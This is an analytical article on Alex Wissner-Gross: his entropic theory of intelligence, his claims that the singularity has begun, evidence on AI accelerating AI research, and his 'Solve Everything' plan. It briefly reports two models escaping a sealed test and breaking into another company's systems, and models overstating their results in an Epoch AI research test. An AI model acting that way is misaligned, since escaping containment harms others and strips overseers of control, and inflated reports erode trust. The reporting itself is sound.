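# Alex Wissner-Gross on AI acceleration and the singularity

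## His 2013 theory of intelligence and his move into AI commentary

Alex Wissner-Gross (born 1981) is an American physicist, computer scientist and investor who writes and speaks about how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. In 2013 he proposed a physical theory of intelligence based on the idea that an intelligent agent acts to keep as many futures open to itself as it can. Since 2025 he has reached a different audience through a daily newsletter, The Innermost Loop, and a podcast, Moonshots, where he claims that the technological singularity is already under way. "Singularity" roughly means a period of technological change so fast that nobody can foresee its outcome, though writers disagree about the details.

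Wissner-Gross earned three bachelor's degrees at MIT in 2003, in physics, electrical engineering and mathematics, and a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 2007. The publications listed on his website cover subjects from nanowires to heart monitoring. In one from 2010, he and the mathematician Cameron Freer applied the physics of light-speed delays to securities trading. Freer also worked with him on the theory of intelligence.

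Wissner-Gross has a financial interest in AI, including its use in physics, a field he tells readers AI is about to transform. According to his current biography on the same site, he is founder and chief scientist of Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a company that builds AI to do physics research. He has also "backed and advised more than 40 technology companies", some directly and some through two vehicles called 021T and Reified. The biography doesn't give the size of his holdings or say how many of those companies work on AI. *Physical Superintelligence*, his newsletter post introducing PSI, opens with the line "The Singularity needs a physics department" and ends with his disclosure that he sits on the company's board and has a financial interest in it. PSI came out of stealth in September 2026 with $58 million, according to Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data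 center efficiency* (2026).

Wissner-Gross has also commented publicly on the work of a company he co-founded. In March 2026 he posted on X about a virtual fly, a simulated body controlled by a model of a fly's brain. It was made by Eon Systems, where he is co-founder and founding advisor. The company then published a technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), in which it expressed surprise at the attention and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

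### The theory and its formula

In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with a system's overall state. Systems tend to drift towards states with more possible arrangements. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this kind of pull an entropic force.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, a five-page letter in the journal Physical Review Letters, changed what gets counted. In place of the arrangements a system could have now, they counted the paths it could follow from now until some later time. They then asked what would happen if a force pushed the system towards positions with a greater diversity of paths ahead. In the short form that Wissner-Gross uses in talks, the force is

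F = T ∇S_τ

- F is the causal entropic force, the push on the system.
- T is the strength of the push. The paper calls it the causal path temperature.
- S_τ is the causal path entropy, the diversity of the paths that the system could take from its present state.
- τ (tau) is the time horizon, or how far ahead those paths run.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which S_τ rises most steeply.

For a countable set of paths with probabilities p, the entropy is −k_B Σ p ln p, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which gives entropy its physical units. When N paths are equally likely, this reduces to k_B ln N.

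Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One way is a dead end that leaves 2 equally likely future paths, and the other is an open hall that leaves 8. In units of k_B, the entropies are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 8 ≈ 2.08, so the force points towards the hall, where entropy is higher. A larger T strengthens the force without changing its direction. If τ is so short that the agent doesn't look ahead to where the hall branches, the two ways look the same and the force disappears.

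The result also depends on the paths being equally likely. If one of the hall's 8 paths had a 93% probability and the other seven had 1% each, the hall's entropy would fall to about 0.39, and the force would point into the dead end. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the theory to groups, treats all available future paths as equally probable, and the same assumption is implicit in most informal accounts of "keeping options open".

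The formula doesn't account for what lies at the end of a path, so it favors eight corridors to empty rooms over two corridors to food. Wissner-Gross finds this attractive because the agent needs no goal, but it is also the source of most of the theory's problems.

### What the simulations did

Wissner-Gross and Freer tested the force in four small computer simulations. In the simplest, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the spot farthest from all the walls.

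The next one was a standard control engineering problem, a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole began hanging straight down, and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. The authors' explanation is that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little extra energy, so more futures are open from that position than from any other. This worked only if the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon τ was longer than the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

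The tool-use puzzle drew on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disk stood for the animal, and a small disk stood for a tool. Another small disk, the target object, sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. The large disk knocked the tool into the tube, where it struck the object and freed it, and the large disk could then push the object about. In the last simulation, two disks in separate compartments succeeded in bringing an object within reach, which required them to pull both ends of a string at the same time.

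The authors believed that no simple physical process had passed such animal tests before. They suggested that the force might be the basis for a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Wissner-Gross went further when speaking to the press. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) quotes him calling the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence".

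In November 2013 Wissner-Gross presented the theory in a TEDx talk near Boston, *An equation for intelligence*. He described the formula as probably the closest thing to an E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen. He also showed a promotional video for Entropica, the software behind the simulations and the name of a start-up he had founded on the idea. In the video, Entropica plays Pong against itself, sends a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and earns money trading stocks. The narrator mentions a little later that the stock was simulated.

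### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism came within three weeks of publication. In *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything*, an article for The New Yorker, psychologist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013), both then at New York University, argued that the examples were handpicked. In their view, the tool puzzle worked because Wissner-Gross had built it so that the "ape" disk had the most options once it could touch the "food" disk. The paper partly supports them. It measures path diversity over every moving part of the system, and a disk stuck in a tube has few paths, so the setup counts freeing it as a gain before the simulation starts.

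Real animals also want particular things. Marcus and Davis pointed out that apes prefer grapes to cucumbers and take the grapes when offered both. Either food leaves an ape about equally free, so the formula barely favors one over the other, yet the ape chooses easily. People who marry deliberately give up options, and people don't generally consider that unintelligent.

In the TEDx talk, Wissner-Gross gave something like an answer to the marriage example, though he did not present it as a reply to anyone. He said that seeking a goal is like passing through a tunnel to reach a wider space, or like locking money into an investment to have more of it later. This is a fair account of commitments, but it doesn't explain the grapes. It also allows almost any choice to count as keeping options open if the theorist can pick the time horizon, and decide what counts as an option, after seeing the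 choice. Marcus and Davis had already made this complaint. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the narrower and much more defensible claim that an agent that already has a goal will usually do better at it by keeping its options open.

Their other complaint was that the physics is "make-believe", because gas particles don't gather in the middle of a box and no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. Philip Ball (2013), a science writer who had liked the paper, partly defended it in *Stuck in the middle again*. He replied that physicists have long learned things by asking what would happen if a system obeyed some invented rule. He thought the paper sober and the Entropica video "rather over the top", and he judged the work to be only "an interesting bit of exploratory physics". Wissner-Gross and Freer had given their own reason to take the force seriously, that natural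 selection might favour creatures that behave as if they felt it. That is possible, but it turns the theory into a claim about animals, and the paper contains no data on animals.

A more technical objection would undercut some of the simulations themselves. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force should be exactly zero for a particle in a box and a cart with a pole. Chance enters these models as small random kicks. If time runs in discrete steps, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, and each step's entropy depends only on the strength of the kicks. Where the kicks are equally strong everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy. The force depends on differences in path entropy between starting points, so it would be zero.

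The walls in the paper bounce particles back, unlike the dead end in the example of the fork, which cuts paths off. Kappen held that a bounced path is the mirror image of an unbounced one, so no paths are lost and the walls do not save the paper's result from his objection. He allowed that his argument might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles if the entropy covers only some of the moving parts, a condition not stated in the paper. If he is right, something other than the stated formula, perhaps the way the software estimated it, balanced the pole.

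Later work in the same line has kept entropy maximisation but added a constraint. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), maximising entropy produces the goal-directed behaviour of complex animals only if the agent must also keep itself in existence. This constraint in effect restores survival as a goal.

Wissner-Gross's favourite outside evidence, computer Go, has a similar gap. In *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, an April 2013 interview with io9, he said that the best Go programs of the time chose the move that preserved "the greatest fraction of possible wins". The programs are good evidence that sampling possible futures helps a player. But the rules of Go give them a goal, winning, so they are poor evidence that intelligence can do without one.

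The remaining claim is fairly modest. A drive to keep options open may produce behaviour that looks purposeful in small worlds whose rules the software already has. Marcus and Davis said they would take the theory seriously as AI once it competed with the best existing systems, but none of the demonstrations in the paper or the talk compared it with those systems.

### From physics to the singularity

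Wissner-Gross was interested in the singularity before he began podcasting. His website lists a 2011 talk at the Singularity Summit, a 2014 talk on the physics of artificial general intelligence, and a 2016 Harvard seminar on "achieving superintelligence". In 2025 he became a regular panellist on Moonshots, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast. He says his newsletter now has more than 100,000 readers.

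The word "singularity", which is central to this commentary, has at least three common meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used it for the result of accelerating change. He argued that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so measures such as computing power per dollar grow exponentially, and he expected the consequences to become overwhelming around 2045. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it for the point after which people can no longer predict what happens next. In a 1993 essay, he argued that this point would come once greater-than-human minds exist, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. The oldest meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work,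 so a machine that outdid people at all such work would design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones.

Kurzweil and Good describe different patterns of growth. Kurzweil's is steady doubling. If capability doubles every year, for example, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. In Good's version, each doubling speeds up the next. If the first takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits within two years, though real limits on chips, energy and experiments would interrupt it well before then. Falling computing prices therefore support Kurzweil's version but are weak evidence for Good's, which requires signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Vinge's version depends on whether informed people can still forecast, and someone could accept either of the other two without accepting his.

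Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. "Most" and "nearly every" are imprecise, which is one reason people disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The io9 interviewer meant a narrower version, in which an AI rewrites itself with no human involved. In 2013, Wissner-Gross thought even this version was possible. He tied it to his theory, along with the suggestion that the urge to control comes before intelligence. He said it was "conceivable" that a self-improving AI would keep modifying itself to get better at maximising its future possibilities. He offered this as a conjecture, and none of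 the four simulations involved a program that could change itself.

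## Since 2025: the claim that the singularity is already under way

Wissner-Gross and his fellow Moonshots panelists (Diamandis, the investor Dave Blundin and the entrepreneur Salim Ismail) were making the claim by August 2025, when they rejected talk of an AI bubble. According to RDCO's *Moonshots EP 190* (2025), a set of notes on the episode, they argued that change had crossed "the singularity threshold" and now moved faster than people could process it.

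Moonshots' *The Singularity is Here* (2025), the 201st episode, followed on October 20. All four panellists agreed that they were living inside the singularity, and Wissner-Gross offered a reason why it seems so ordinary. RDCO's *Moonshots EP 201* paraphrases him as saying that the singularity looks like a vertical line from 1900, but spacetime feels smooth from inside it.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had used nearly the same image in June, when he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This describes the view from any point on an exponential curve. It was as true in 1900 or 1960 as it is now, so the image isn't evidence that the present is special.

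In a TEDxBoston talk that probably dates from the end of 2025, Wissner-Gross said that the cost of intelligence is falling 40-fold a year, according to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why the Future of Intelligence Is Already Here*. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $25 in a year and about 63 cents in two. By comparison, Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, amounts to 1.4-fold growth a year. The decline is striking if the figure is right, but falling prices are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion.

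By 2026 the newsletter was describing the singularity as already under way. Many issues open with a sentence about what the Singularity, capitalized, is doing. It is "now doing original physics" in *Welcome to February 16, 2026* and "the weather now, not the forecast" in *Welcome to April 27, 2026*. In *Welcome to August 17, 2026* it "has gone local", because a capable model now fits in a 17-gigabyte file. These openings are funny, and they let almost any news serve as evidence of a singularity. A small model that runs on a laptop would benefit its users whether or not a singularity had begun.

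### His date for AGI and his definitions

Wissner-Gross thinks AGI is already several years old. In Moonshots (2025), an October episode he missed, Diamandis said Wissner-Gross believed AGI had existed for at least five years. Parzival, in *ASI pill*, a podcast built from Wissner-Gross's Moonshots appearances, gives Wissner-Gross's date as summer 2020, when OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and Wissner-Gross appears to count this as the discovery that mattered.

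GPT-3 was general in one sense, since a single program could attempt translation, trivia and code without retraining. But it was bad at most of what it attempted, and got only about one in ten five-digit additions right. It therefore fails the usual definition of AGI. Wissner-Gross is in effect dating AGI from the arrival of the method, while other people are waiting for the capabilities it is meant to produce. Ismail complained in the October episode that he had counted 14 definitions of AGI and no test for it. Diamandis then declared that AGI was here.

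Wissner-Gross gave his fullest account of the singularity in April 2026, in *SpaceX Goes Public, Claude’s Mythos Release, and the US Data Center Delay* (2026). A viewer had asked whether we are in it, given that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said we are not. Wissner-Gross answered by elimination:

- He rejected the idea of an event horizon beyond which nobody can see. He said he had a reasonable set of probabilities for what comes after the intelligence explosion. (He credited this definition to Kurzweil, though it is closer to Vinge's.)
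- He rejected the idea of a sudden jump. Progress from the first GPT models to the present looked to him like a series of smooth S-shaped curves, which resemble a jump only to someone who has looked away for a few years.
- He kept two definitions of his own. One is "every sci-fi trope everywhere all at once". The other is a set of inventions and discoveries that were "technologically predestined" to arrive together.

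He concluded from this that we are in the singularity, but that doesn't follow. If the standard definitions fail, we could just as well drop the word. Neither of his replacement definitions includes a threshold for checking whether the world has reached the singularity, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that an invention was predestined.

The metaphor from episode 201 also fits this answer badly. A traveller could cross the event horizon of a large black hole without noticing anything, so smoothness from inside is a feature of the horizon, and he rejected the horizon as the definition. The singularity lies further in, where the known laws of physics break down.

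RDCO's *Welcome to April 26, 2026* (2026) quotes him giving another definition of the singularity, "what intelligence does when it stops being scarce". In *Welcome to August 16, 2026* he passed on a "financial definition" from an unnamed observer, in which capital flows are so vast that competitors instantly remove any bottleneck. That makes four definitions in about four months, and they describe different things. Intelligence could become plentiful while power stations still took years to build, which would meet the April definition but not the August one.

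### The newsletter of July 26, 2026

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026) is a fair sample of the newsletter's style of argument. It opens with the line "The Singularity is now the news cycle" and covers about forty items in eight paragraphs, with the most space given to Claude Opus 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic.

| What the items bear on | Examples from the issue |
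|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 1,171 job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic; a prediction that automating AI research will look like data cleaning; an OpenAI employee who would press a "magic slowdown button"; Opus 5's rating below Anthropic's red line for automated research |
| Capability or investment | Opus 5's benchmark records; an AI that flew a $129 drone to find and follow a person; $725 billion committed to data centres; a $200 billion deal between Samsung and Broadcom |
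| Neither | Cloned yaks in Tibet; a possible moon 73 light-years away; Apple's smart glasses; shareable ChatGPT pets; speculation that some unidentified aerial objects are pre-human technology |

Only the first row could support the claim of an intelligence explosion, and it is weak evidence because job listings show what companies hope to do. Some of the listings are for staff to measure when the self-improvement loop accelerates, which suggests that the companies haven't yet clearly seen this happen. The prediction and the slowdown button are opinions. The red line is the only item based on testing, and Opus 5 was below it.

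Three weeks later, Wissner-Gross had stronger evidence. *Welcome to August 15, 2026* covers a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more powerful than any it offered. Anthropic also admitted that its tests of AI research ability had "saturated", meaning that they had become too easy to distinguish one strong model from another. Claude was by then writing most of the code merged into the company's production software. But the observers he quoted placed the takeoff in the future, concluding that "2027 is the takeoff".

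The second row is much better supported, and here he included a result that weakens his own case. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, four times the previous best, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. He wrote that "the leap evaporates" on other puzzle games the model had not seen. Opus 5 had probably become good at one genre of test without becoming much better at learning new games. In *Welcome to August 13, 2026* he reported that the same model scored 96.2% when working with Anthropic's coding tool. That run used the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so it doesn't show how well the model plays unseen ones.

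He deserves credit for printing such results, and the July issue also mentions that support for nearby data centres had fallen to 27%. But the format is poorly suited to showing that progress is accelerating. Each paragraph opens with a thesis, such as "Silicon is now a financial instrument", and then lists illustrations of it. Hardly any of them compare the speed of change now with the speed a year or two earlier, and a list of forty impressive things from one week can't show acceleration without that comparison.

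### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement has begun, since leading labs use their models to help build the next ones. The summary of *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a February episode of Moonshots, treats that as enough to call the singularity "an ongoing process". Good's argument also requires each generation to bring the next one sooner.

Whether that happens depends on how fast AI increases research effort compared with how fast further improvements get harder. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. If effective research effort also doubles each time, every doubling takes a year and growth is steadily exponential. If effort triples each time, each doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit within three years. If effort grows by only half each time, each doubling takes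 a third longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI keeps contributing more.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-developed case that the difficulty of further progress will prevent a singularity, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, keeping up the doubling of chip density came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argued that one slow step keeps a whole process slow, however fast the other steps become, and that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in what computers can do. He concluded that a claim as extraordinary as Good's needs far better evidence than its defenders have given.

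The usual reply to Thorstad is that AI changes the supply of researchers, since a lab can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. This is a serious objection to the analogy with chip design, where every extra researcher was a person who had to be trained and paid. But research would then be limited by chips and experiments, so the reply doesn't fully answer Thorstad. His paper predates the current models, and the question now depends on measurements.

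AI models did poorly on the most direct test so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and had already been exposed to the human method.

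Wissner-Gross had reported a similar pattern in August. In 153 autonomous runs of eight days each, Claude Fable 5 worked on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Innermost Loop, the runs closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, "though no run invented ...". Both findings indicate that current systems are good at tuning and combining known techniques, a large part of research work, but much weaker at producing new ones. He added that another automated loop had made one numerical routine run 232 times faster, so invention may sometimes be possible where a computer can score each attempt immediately.

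Results for whole companies are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

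Both statements can be true. AI may be doing a large share of the work while the work gets harder, as in the steady case in the example above. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But the October statement deserves more weight for now, because it came with figures, while the November one was an executive's judgement about his own products.

The best evidence for acceleration is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. It scored 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* said this was above the earlier trend. The previous high was 169, and the top score had been rising about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. A week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. This is a real sign of faster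 progress, but it covers a short period, and the scores don't show whether the cause was AI labour, more chips or better ideas from people.

### The claim under the three definitions

Kurzweil's version, steady exponential growth, best fits the evidence of falling prices, rising scores and spending on data centres. It is also the least demanding version. If exponential growth is enough, the singularity was already under way when Kurzweil published his book in 2005. To say that it has arrived well before Kurzweil's date of 2045, Wissner-Gross would need to show that the consequences are already overwhelming. The newsletter items about jobs and investment show large effects, but people are still running the companies and planning around these effects.

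The evidence above leaves Good's version open. AI is clearly helping, but nobody has yet shown that its help is shortening the time from one advance to the next.

By Vinge's version, in which the future becomes unforeseeable, Wissner-Gross's own account implies that the singularity is not under way. He says he can see past the intelligence explosion well enough to assign probabilities, and he publishes dates. Parzival summarises a roadmap in which AI solves mathematics and software in bulk by 2027 and physics and chemistry between 2028 and 2031, and the first parts of a swarm of solar-powered computers are deployed between 2032 and 2035. He may be wrong, but his ten-year timetable shows that he still considers the future foreseeable.

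Other people's forecasts have also held up better than Vinge's version of the singularity would suggest. The Innermost Loop reported in February that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI takeoff, had graded progress in 2025 at nearly 65% of the pace it predicted. By August, The Innermost Loop put the figure at 70 to 90%, with AI able to automate coding expected around late 2027. Events were behind the scenario's schedule but recognisably the ones it had described.

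### Altman, Hassabis and Clark

In July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Wissner-Gross opened his July 26 issue by reporting that Altman "agrees". It isn't clear that they agree on much beyond the word. Fortune (2026) took Altman to mean AI that surpasses humans. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) took him to mean AI that can improve itself. Zahn's reading is closer to Good's idea, and it would be a change from 2025, when Altman made clear in *The Gentle Singularity* that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

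Altman's remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) discussed both events and argued that Altman was wrong.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has said more cautiously that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The phrase implies that the singularity has not yet begun. In August he told his staff that AGI felt "close at hand", according to *Welcome to August 5, 2026*. By Wissner-Gross's dating, AGI had already existed for six years. The two men could agree on everything a model can do and would still disagree about whether AGI exists.

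Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "singularity" the most loosely of the three. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) includes a short story that tries to imagine a positive singularity. In another issue of the newsletter, Clark wrote that "as we get deeper into the singularity" very strange things will happen to prices, with computers becoming more expensive because of high demand from AI systems. He seems to mean a long economic transition that has started but will get stranger. Of the three usages, this is the closest to Wissner-Gross's.

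All four men use the word "singularity" and sense that something very large is happening. All four also have a financial interest in AI. Their agreement is weak evidence for any particular version of the claim, because only Altman's version, on one reading, would require AI to be improving itself.

### Could anything refute it?

RDCO noted that the panel's consensus in episode 201 is "unfalsifiable by its own relativistic framing", which is a valid criticism of the metaphor. If the singularity feels ordinary from the inside, ordinary life is no evidence against it, while dramatic news counts in its favour.

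The underlying claim can still be defended, because people can detect acceleration on a smooth curve by comparing its slope at two different times, though not at any single moment. If the doubling time is shrinking, as Good's version requires, people living through it can measure that as well as anyone looking back from 2100.

A testable version would therefore be that AI is shortening the time between comparable advances. It would count against this claim if Epoch's index returned to about 14 points a year through 2027 while AI took over more of the research. Several more releases above the trend, with no matching jump in chips or staff, would count in its favour. The test is imperfect because a line that looks straight on one scale can curve upwards on another, so it would be wise to choose the measure beforehand.

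Wissner-Gross has not tied the claim to a test of this kind. He came closest in a second TEDxBoston talk, summarised in Recall's *The Next 10 Years of AI Will Change Everything* (2026). He allowed that a "mini winter" could follow if investment in data centres doesn't bring the leading labs enough revenue within two years, and he expected progress to continue unless it hits an unforeseen limit. Either event would damage his forecasts, but he could still claim that the singularity has begun, because he has defined it without a threshold or a starting date.

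## February 2026: Solve Everything and the plan for abundance by 2035

Wissner-Gross's fullest account of what people should do with the singularity is *Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035* (Wissner-Gross and Diamandis, 2026), a free online essay of about 50,000 words. The two men use "abundance" to mean that things like medicine, energy and expert advice become cheap enough for everyone to afford. They call the essay a "field manual" rather than a forecast, according to chapter notes by Ray Data Co (RDCO). But when Wissner-Gross announced it in The Innermost Loop, he gave dates and wrote that every field was advancing "on a predictable schedule", so it is fair to check those dates.

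The argument starts from the theory that each great revolution in history made one scarce thing plentiful. He laid this out on the Moonshots episode that introduced the essay, transcribed in StationLM's *The AI CEO Arrives* (2026). The scientific revolution reduced ignorance with the scientific method, the industrial revolution replaced muscle with engines, and the digital revolution overcame distance with bits. Expert attention, such as a doctor's hour or a physicist's year, is still scarce. The new tool for overcoming that scarcity is the token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes. He expects its price to fall towards the cost of the electricity used to produce it.

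Ismail objected that a lot of scarcity comes from regulation, bad incentives and entrenched power. Wissner-Gross called this an important point and replied that the question is whether it is easier to enlarge the pie or to redistribute it.

### How a field becomes "solved"

On the podcast, Wissner-Gross said that a field is solved when people can get more solutions by adding computing power. Solving mathematics in this sense doesn't mean proving every theorem. According to Ray Data Co, the essay also sets a stricter test: the automated system must reliably beat experts, and its failures must be easy to see.

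To get there, a field needs what the authors call the Industrial Intelligence Stack. Ray Data Co lists its nine layers:

1. Purpose and payoff: what the field is trying to achieve, and what success is worth.
2. Task taxonomy: a map of the separate tasks involved.
3. Observability: data that show whether anyone is making progress.
4. Targeting System: a public measure of success.
5. Models: the AI itself.
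6. Actuation: the robots, lab equipment and software that turn answers into actions.
7. Verification and red teaming: independent checks, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.
8. Governance and incentives.
9. Distribution and maintenance.

Solve Everything gives the most weight to the fourth layer, the Targeting System, which has to be clear, hard to game, and tied to payment. In its health care example, a clinic that counts patients seen per hour gets short visits, while one that counts patients still healthy five years later would work quite differently. Governments would put money in escrow and release it only when someone hit the target. According to Ray Data Co, the funding would come from redirecting 1% of national budgets and tying 10% of city capital budgets to results.

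Blundin gave a practical reason to build the measure before setting the AI to work. He often runs about 250 AI agents in parallel and said that if the structure around them is even slightly wrong, he gets "a $2,000 bill and a bunch of crap".

Once a target is met, the field is supposed to turn from a craft into a cheap utility, and its backers put the gains into the next target. Solve Everything calls this loop the Abundance Flywheel. Its weakness is that if a solved service ends up as cheap and ordinary as tap water, competition will have passed most of the gains to its users, and there may not be much profit left to reinvest. Governments could tax the gains or keep funding new targets themselves, but then the loop would no longer sustain itself.

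"Solve Everything" uses AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as its model for the whole process. Wissner-Gross said that finding one structure used to take a doctoral student five years or more, and that the program found millions "almost overnight". Ray Data Co notes that the essay credits the layers beneath the program, including plentiful data and CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

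This history fits the stack well, but not the word "overnight". CASP began in 1994, and researchers had been depositing measured structures in a public data bank since 1971. The breakthrough came in 2020, with AlphaFold 2. Few of the fields the authors hope to solve have an archive like that. AlphaFold 2 was also narrow. In Web Directions' *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left*, a speaker who appears to be John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, says, "We are not a model of the entire cell." The essay's timetable for biology depends on such a model.

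### Mathematics and organs on the six stages

The authors grade fields on a scale from L0 to L5. Applied to mathematics and to the manufacture of human organs, it looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Meaning | Mathematics | Organ manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | No agreed rules (the Muddle) | Mathematicians dispute what counts as a proof | Doctors dispute what counts as a working organ |
| L1 | Measurable | A proof is right or wrong | Doctors can track how well an organ works, and for how long |
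| L2 | Repeatable by a standard procedure | A computer checks each step of a proof | A laboratory can make the same working organ every time |
| L3 | AI handles 80% of routine work | AI finds and checks most ordinary proofs | AI runs most of the design, printing and testing |
| L4 | Buyers pay for results | A price per theorem | A price per working organ, delivered on time |
| L5 | Cheap, and limited only by computing power | Proofs on demand | Organs on demand |

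Mathematics passed L0 long ago. It reached L2 with software such as Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and now appears to be at or near L3. It moved fast because failed attempts do no harm. An AI can try a million bad proofs, and the checker will reject them all. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide which theorems are worth proving.

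Organ manufacture is somewhere between L1 and L2. Until recently, printers could not make thick tissue with blood vessels that would survive, according to Pitt School of Medicine's *Could 3D-Printed Organs End the Donor Shortage?*. Soto-Gutiérrez, a researcher there, says a new printing method has changed this, and he wants to build factories for organs on demand within the next decade. That is close to the essay's timetable, but it is a researcher's hope for his own field, and he makes no promise about regulators.

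Testing manufactured organs in patients takes longer than printing them. The essay's biology phase ends in 2031, so surgeons would have to implant the organs by the end of 2026 to have five-year results by then. Regulators could reasonably approve an organ on one-year results and keep following the patients, which would move the implant deadline to the end of 2030. Animal tests and small safety trials would still have to come first. More computing power could improve the design and perhaps reduce the number of failed trials, but it can't shorten the time needed to observe patients after surgery.

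Ismail raised the general version of this problem on the podcast. He said the stages describe what has happened in some industries but don't predict what will happen in others, since industries get stuck, as self-driving cars did. Wissner-Gross replied that "it's only a model" and that the central point stands whether there are six levels or seven. This doesn't answer Ismail's objection, because a field can stay at L2 for decades and the scale gives no way to predict when it will move.

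### The dates, the moonshots and the 18-month window

The essay divides the decade into three phases:

- 2026–2027: mathematics, code and physics.
- 2028–2031: chemistry, materials science and biology, with a simulated "Virtual Cell" turning the human body into "a software problem".
- 2032–2035: energy, climate, food and infrastructure.

Sources differ on which phase of the plan includes physics. Wissner-Gross's written summary puts it in the first phase, but on the podcast he grouped it with chemistry and biology, and Ray Data Co lists only mathematics and computer science for the first phase. This affects how to score the forecast, because a good year for physics could be on schedule or well ahead of it, depending on the version used.

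Each phase is supposed to help the next, so that solving mathematics leads to solving physics, then to new materials, then to fusion power. This is plausible in places, but much less so for medicine, since unsolved mathematics is not what prevents surgeons from using printed kidneys.

The fifteen moonshots are the hardest targets the authors could think of, on the theory that tools built for the hardest problem in a field will also solve the easier ones. Ray Data Co describes the measures of success for several of them. For clean energy, the measure is electricity below $0.02 per kilowatt-hour from fusion and orbital solar power, and for organs, it is a "Biofab Delivery Guarantee". The energy phase ends in 2035. In the essay's scene set in 2030, people already subscribe to "Normal Liver Function" instead of buying pills.

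A third moonshot is to double the healthy human lifespan. The authors imagine that by 2035 people will have reached longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy every year. The electricity target is good because anyone can check a price, but the lifespan target is bad by the authors' own standards. Nobody can observe a doubled lifespan within ten years, so the judges would have to rely on a stand-in such as blood markers, which a drug could improve without extending anyone's life.

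Steven Boykey Sidley, who reviewed the essay in *The giddy side of AI* (Daily Friend, 2026), felt his scepticism "start to glow hot" but set it aside for a day because pessimists already get plenty of attention. He thought that none of the goals was unrealistic in principle, and that only the timeline and fair distribution were open to debate. This is too generous to some of the goals, such as uploading a human mind and explaining consciousness, because there is no accepted test for having done either. These problems are at L0 on the essay's own scale, a level at which more computing power doesn't help.

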